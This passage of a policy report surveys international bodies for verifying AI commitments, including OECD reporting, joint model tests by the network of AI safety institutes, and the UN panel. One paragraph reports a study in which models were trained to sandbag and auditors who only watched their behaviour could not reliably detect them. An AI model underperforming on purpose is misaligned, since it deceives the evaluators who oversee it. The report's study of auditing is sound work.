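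Publishing a framework is also only loosely related to how safe a company's practices are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. xAI has a Seoul framework, Mistral signed the commitments but had not published a framework by METR's last count, and DeepSeek never signed. The index covers what companies do as well as whether they published a framework, though the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI and others might dispute its reviewers' judgements.

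National and regional laws have begun to fill part of the gap. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. This creates a monitor for developers subject to Californian law, but it does not help governments such as China's or Brazil's get their own evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promise. Nor does it cover Chinese companies that build and use their models only in China.

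### Institutes that can test a model

The organisations described so far collect documents, but a network of government institutes can test models. Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

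The new name drops the word "safety", but it describes the network's most useful work more accurately. Members have run several joint tests to see whether teams in different countries get comparable results. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, questions in several languages, and whether it invented information missing from a text it was given. Small differences in method could change the results.

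A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated thousands of harmful requests and checked whether the models refused them. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The teams also used another AI model to grade the answers, but found that people still needed to check its grades. In mid-2025 a third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking. An agent's score depended partly on settings such as how much text it could produce, and the teams learned more from reading what the agent did at each step than from the final result alone.

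If two competent teams can get different scores from the same model, a treaty that sets a maximum evaluation score would also have to specify the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the method of grading. The network is well placed to write these instructions because its members have already seen which details matter.

The exercises provide less evidence about whether the institutes could verify a rival's evaluations. The models in the first two had public weights, so nobody had to negotiate access or protect a developer's secrets. The participants were also friendly governments with no reason to deceive each other. Institutes test some companies' unreleased models, but by agreement, and a company could withdraw. The Chinese government would put little trust in the American institute's test of an American company's model.

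The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) makes national laboratories more trustworthy by requiring them to keep passing proficiency tests before it will send them samples from an inspection, and by sending each sample to at least two laboratories. An AI agreement could apply the same rules to institutes and require at least one to come from a country with no stake in the result. An organiser could test the institutes' skill by hiding a dangerous ability in a model and seeing which teams found it.

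Existing research suggests that many teams would fail to detect models that deliberately underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an exercise in which one team trained models to perform worse than they could and another tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably when it only observed the models' behaviour. Further training exposed hidden abilities more consistently, but it requires access to the model's weights, which is the access developers are most reluctant to give.

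Participants in the AI meetings of summer 2026 generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed beyond the government institutes, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They also wanted more data on how people use AI in practice, though they admitted it was difficult to collect. Universities and non-profits could add expertise and would be less tied to one government, but they would need the same legal right to examine models.

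### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which has inspection powers. One is a scientific panel whose 40 members summarise existing research in a yearly report, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, which the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* ranks as the most consequential document it lists. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, and its members cannot demand records from a company or a state.

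The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Participants can compare national policies, but governments that attend do not have to report on their own conduct or answer questions about it. The Dialogue could not provide the independent oversight that Guterres requested at Bridgetown.

The panel could still help a verifier by advising on when to lower compute thresholds as algorithms improve. If the United States and China each relied on its own scientists, they might disagree for years. An estimate from a panel with members from both countries would be harder to dismiss, although the American government opposed the panel and might ignore its advice.

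### More time or more power

These bodies have much of a record on only one of the five measures, participation. Their access rarely goes beyond what a company or government chooses to write, except where a developer lets an institute test its models. Outsiders such as METR have done most of the detection. The OECD's strongest penalty is to remove an organisation from a web page. The OECD set up its system quickly, receiving the first report less than a year after the G7 ministers' promise, but a company files only once a year, which is not often enough to catch a training run that takes a month.

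| System | What more time could bring | What governments left out |
|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | More filers and more comparable answers | A duty to file and any check on the truth |
| Council of Europe convention | Ratifications and the first reports | Defence, most research before release, and penalties |
| UNESCO assessments | More countries | Binding limits and independent findings |
| Seoul commitments | More and clearer frameworks | An official monitor |
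| Network of institutes | Common testing methods | A right to examine models, and China |
| UN panel and dialogue | Better shared evidence | Military AI and inspection |

Governments can later give an existing body powers it lacks, as they did when they authorized the UN's aviation agency to conduct compulsory audits. The OECD already has an example in its own Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999. Under the convention, officials from two other countries visit each party, question its prosecutors and companies, and draft a public report that the country cannot block.

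Those reviews can be uncomfortable for powerful members. In 2006 Britain stopped a corruption investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the British defence company BAE Systems. The OECD's bribery group criticised Britain severely in 2008, and Parliament passed a much stronger bribery law in 2010. The OECD can therefore do more than collect AI questionnaires, if its members ask it to.

But bribery reviewers, like reviewers of money-laundering controls, judge a country's laws and prosecutions and do not count equipment or test software. To check a compute limit, the OECD would need engineers and a treaty that let them into data centres. It would also need the cooperation of China, which belongs to neither the OECD nor the bribery convention and would have little reason to trust inspectors who answered mainly to the United States and its allies.
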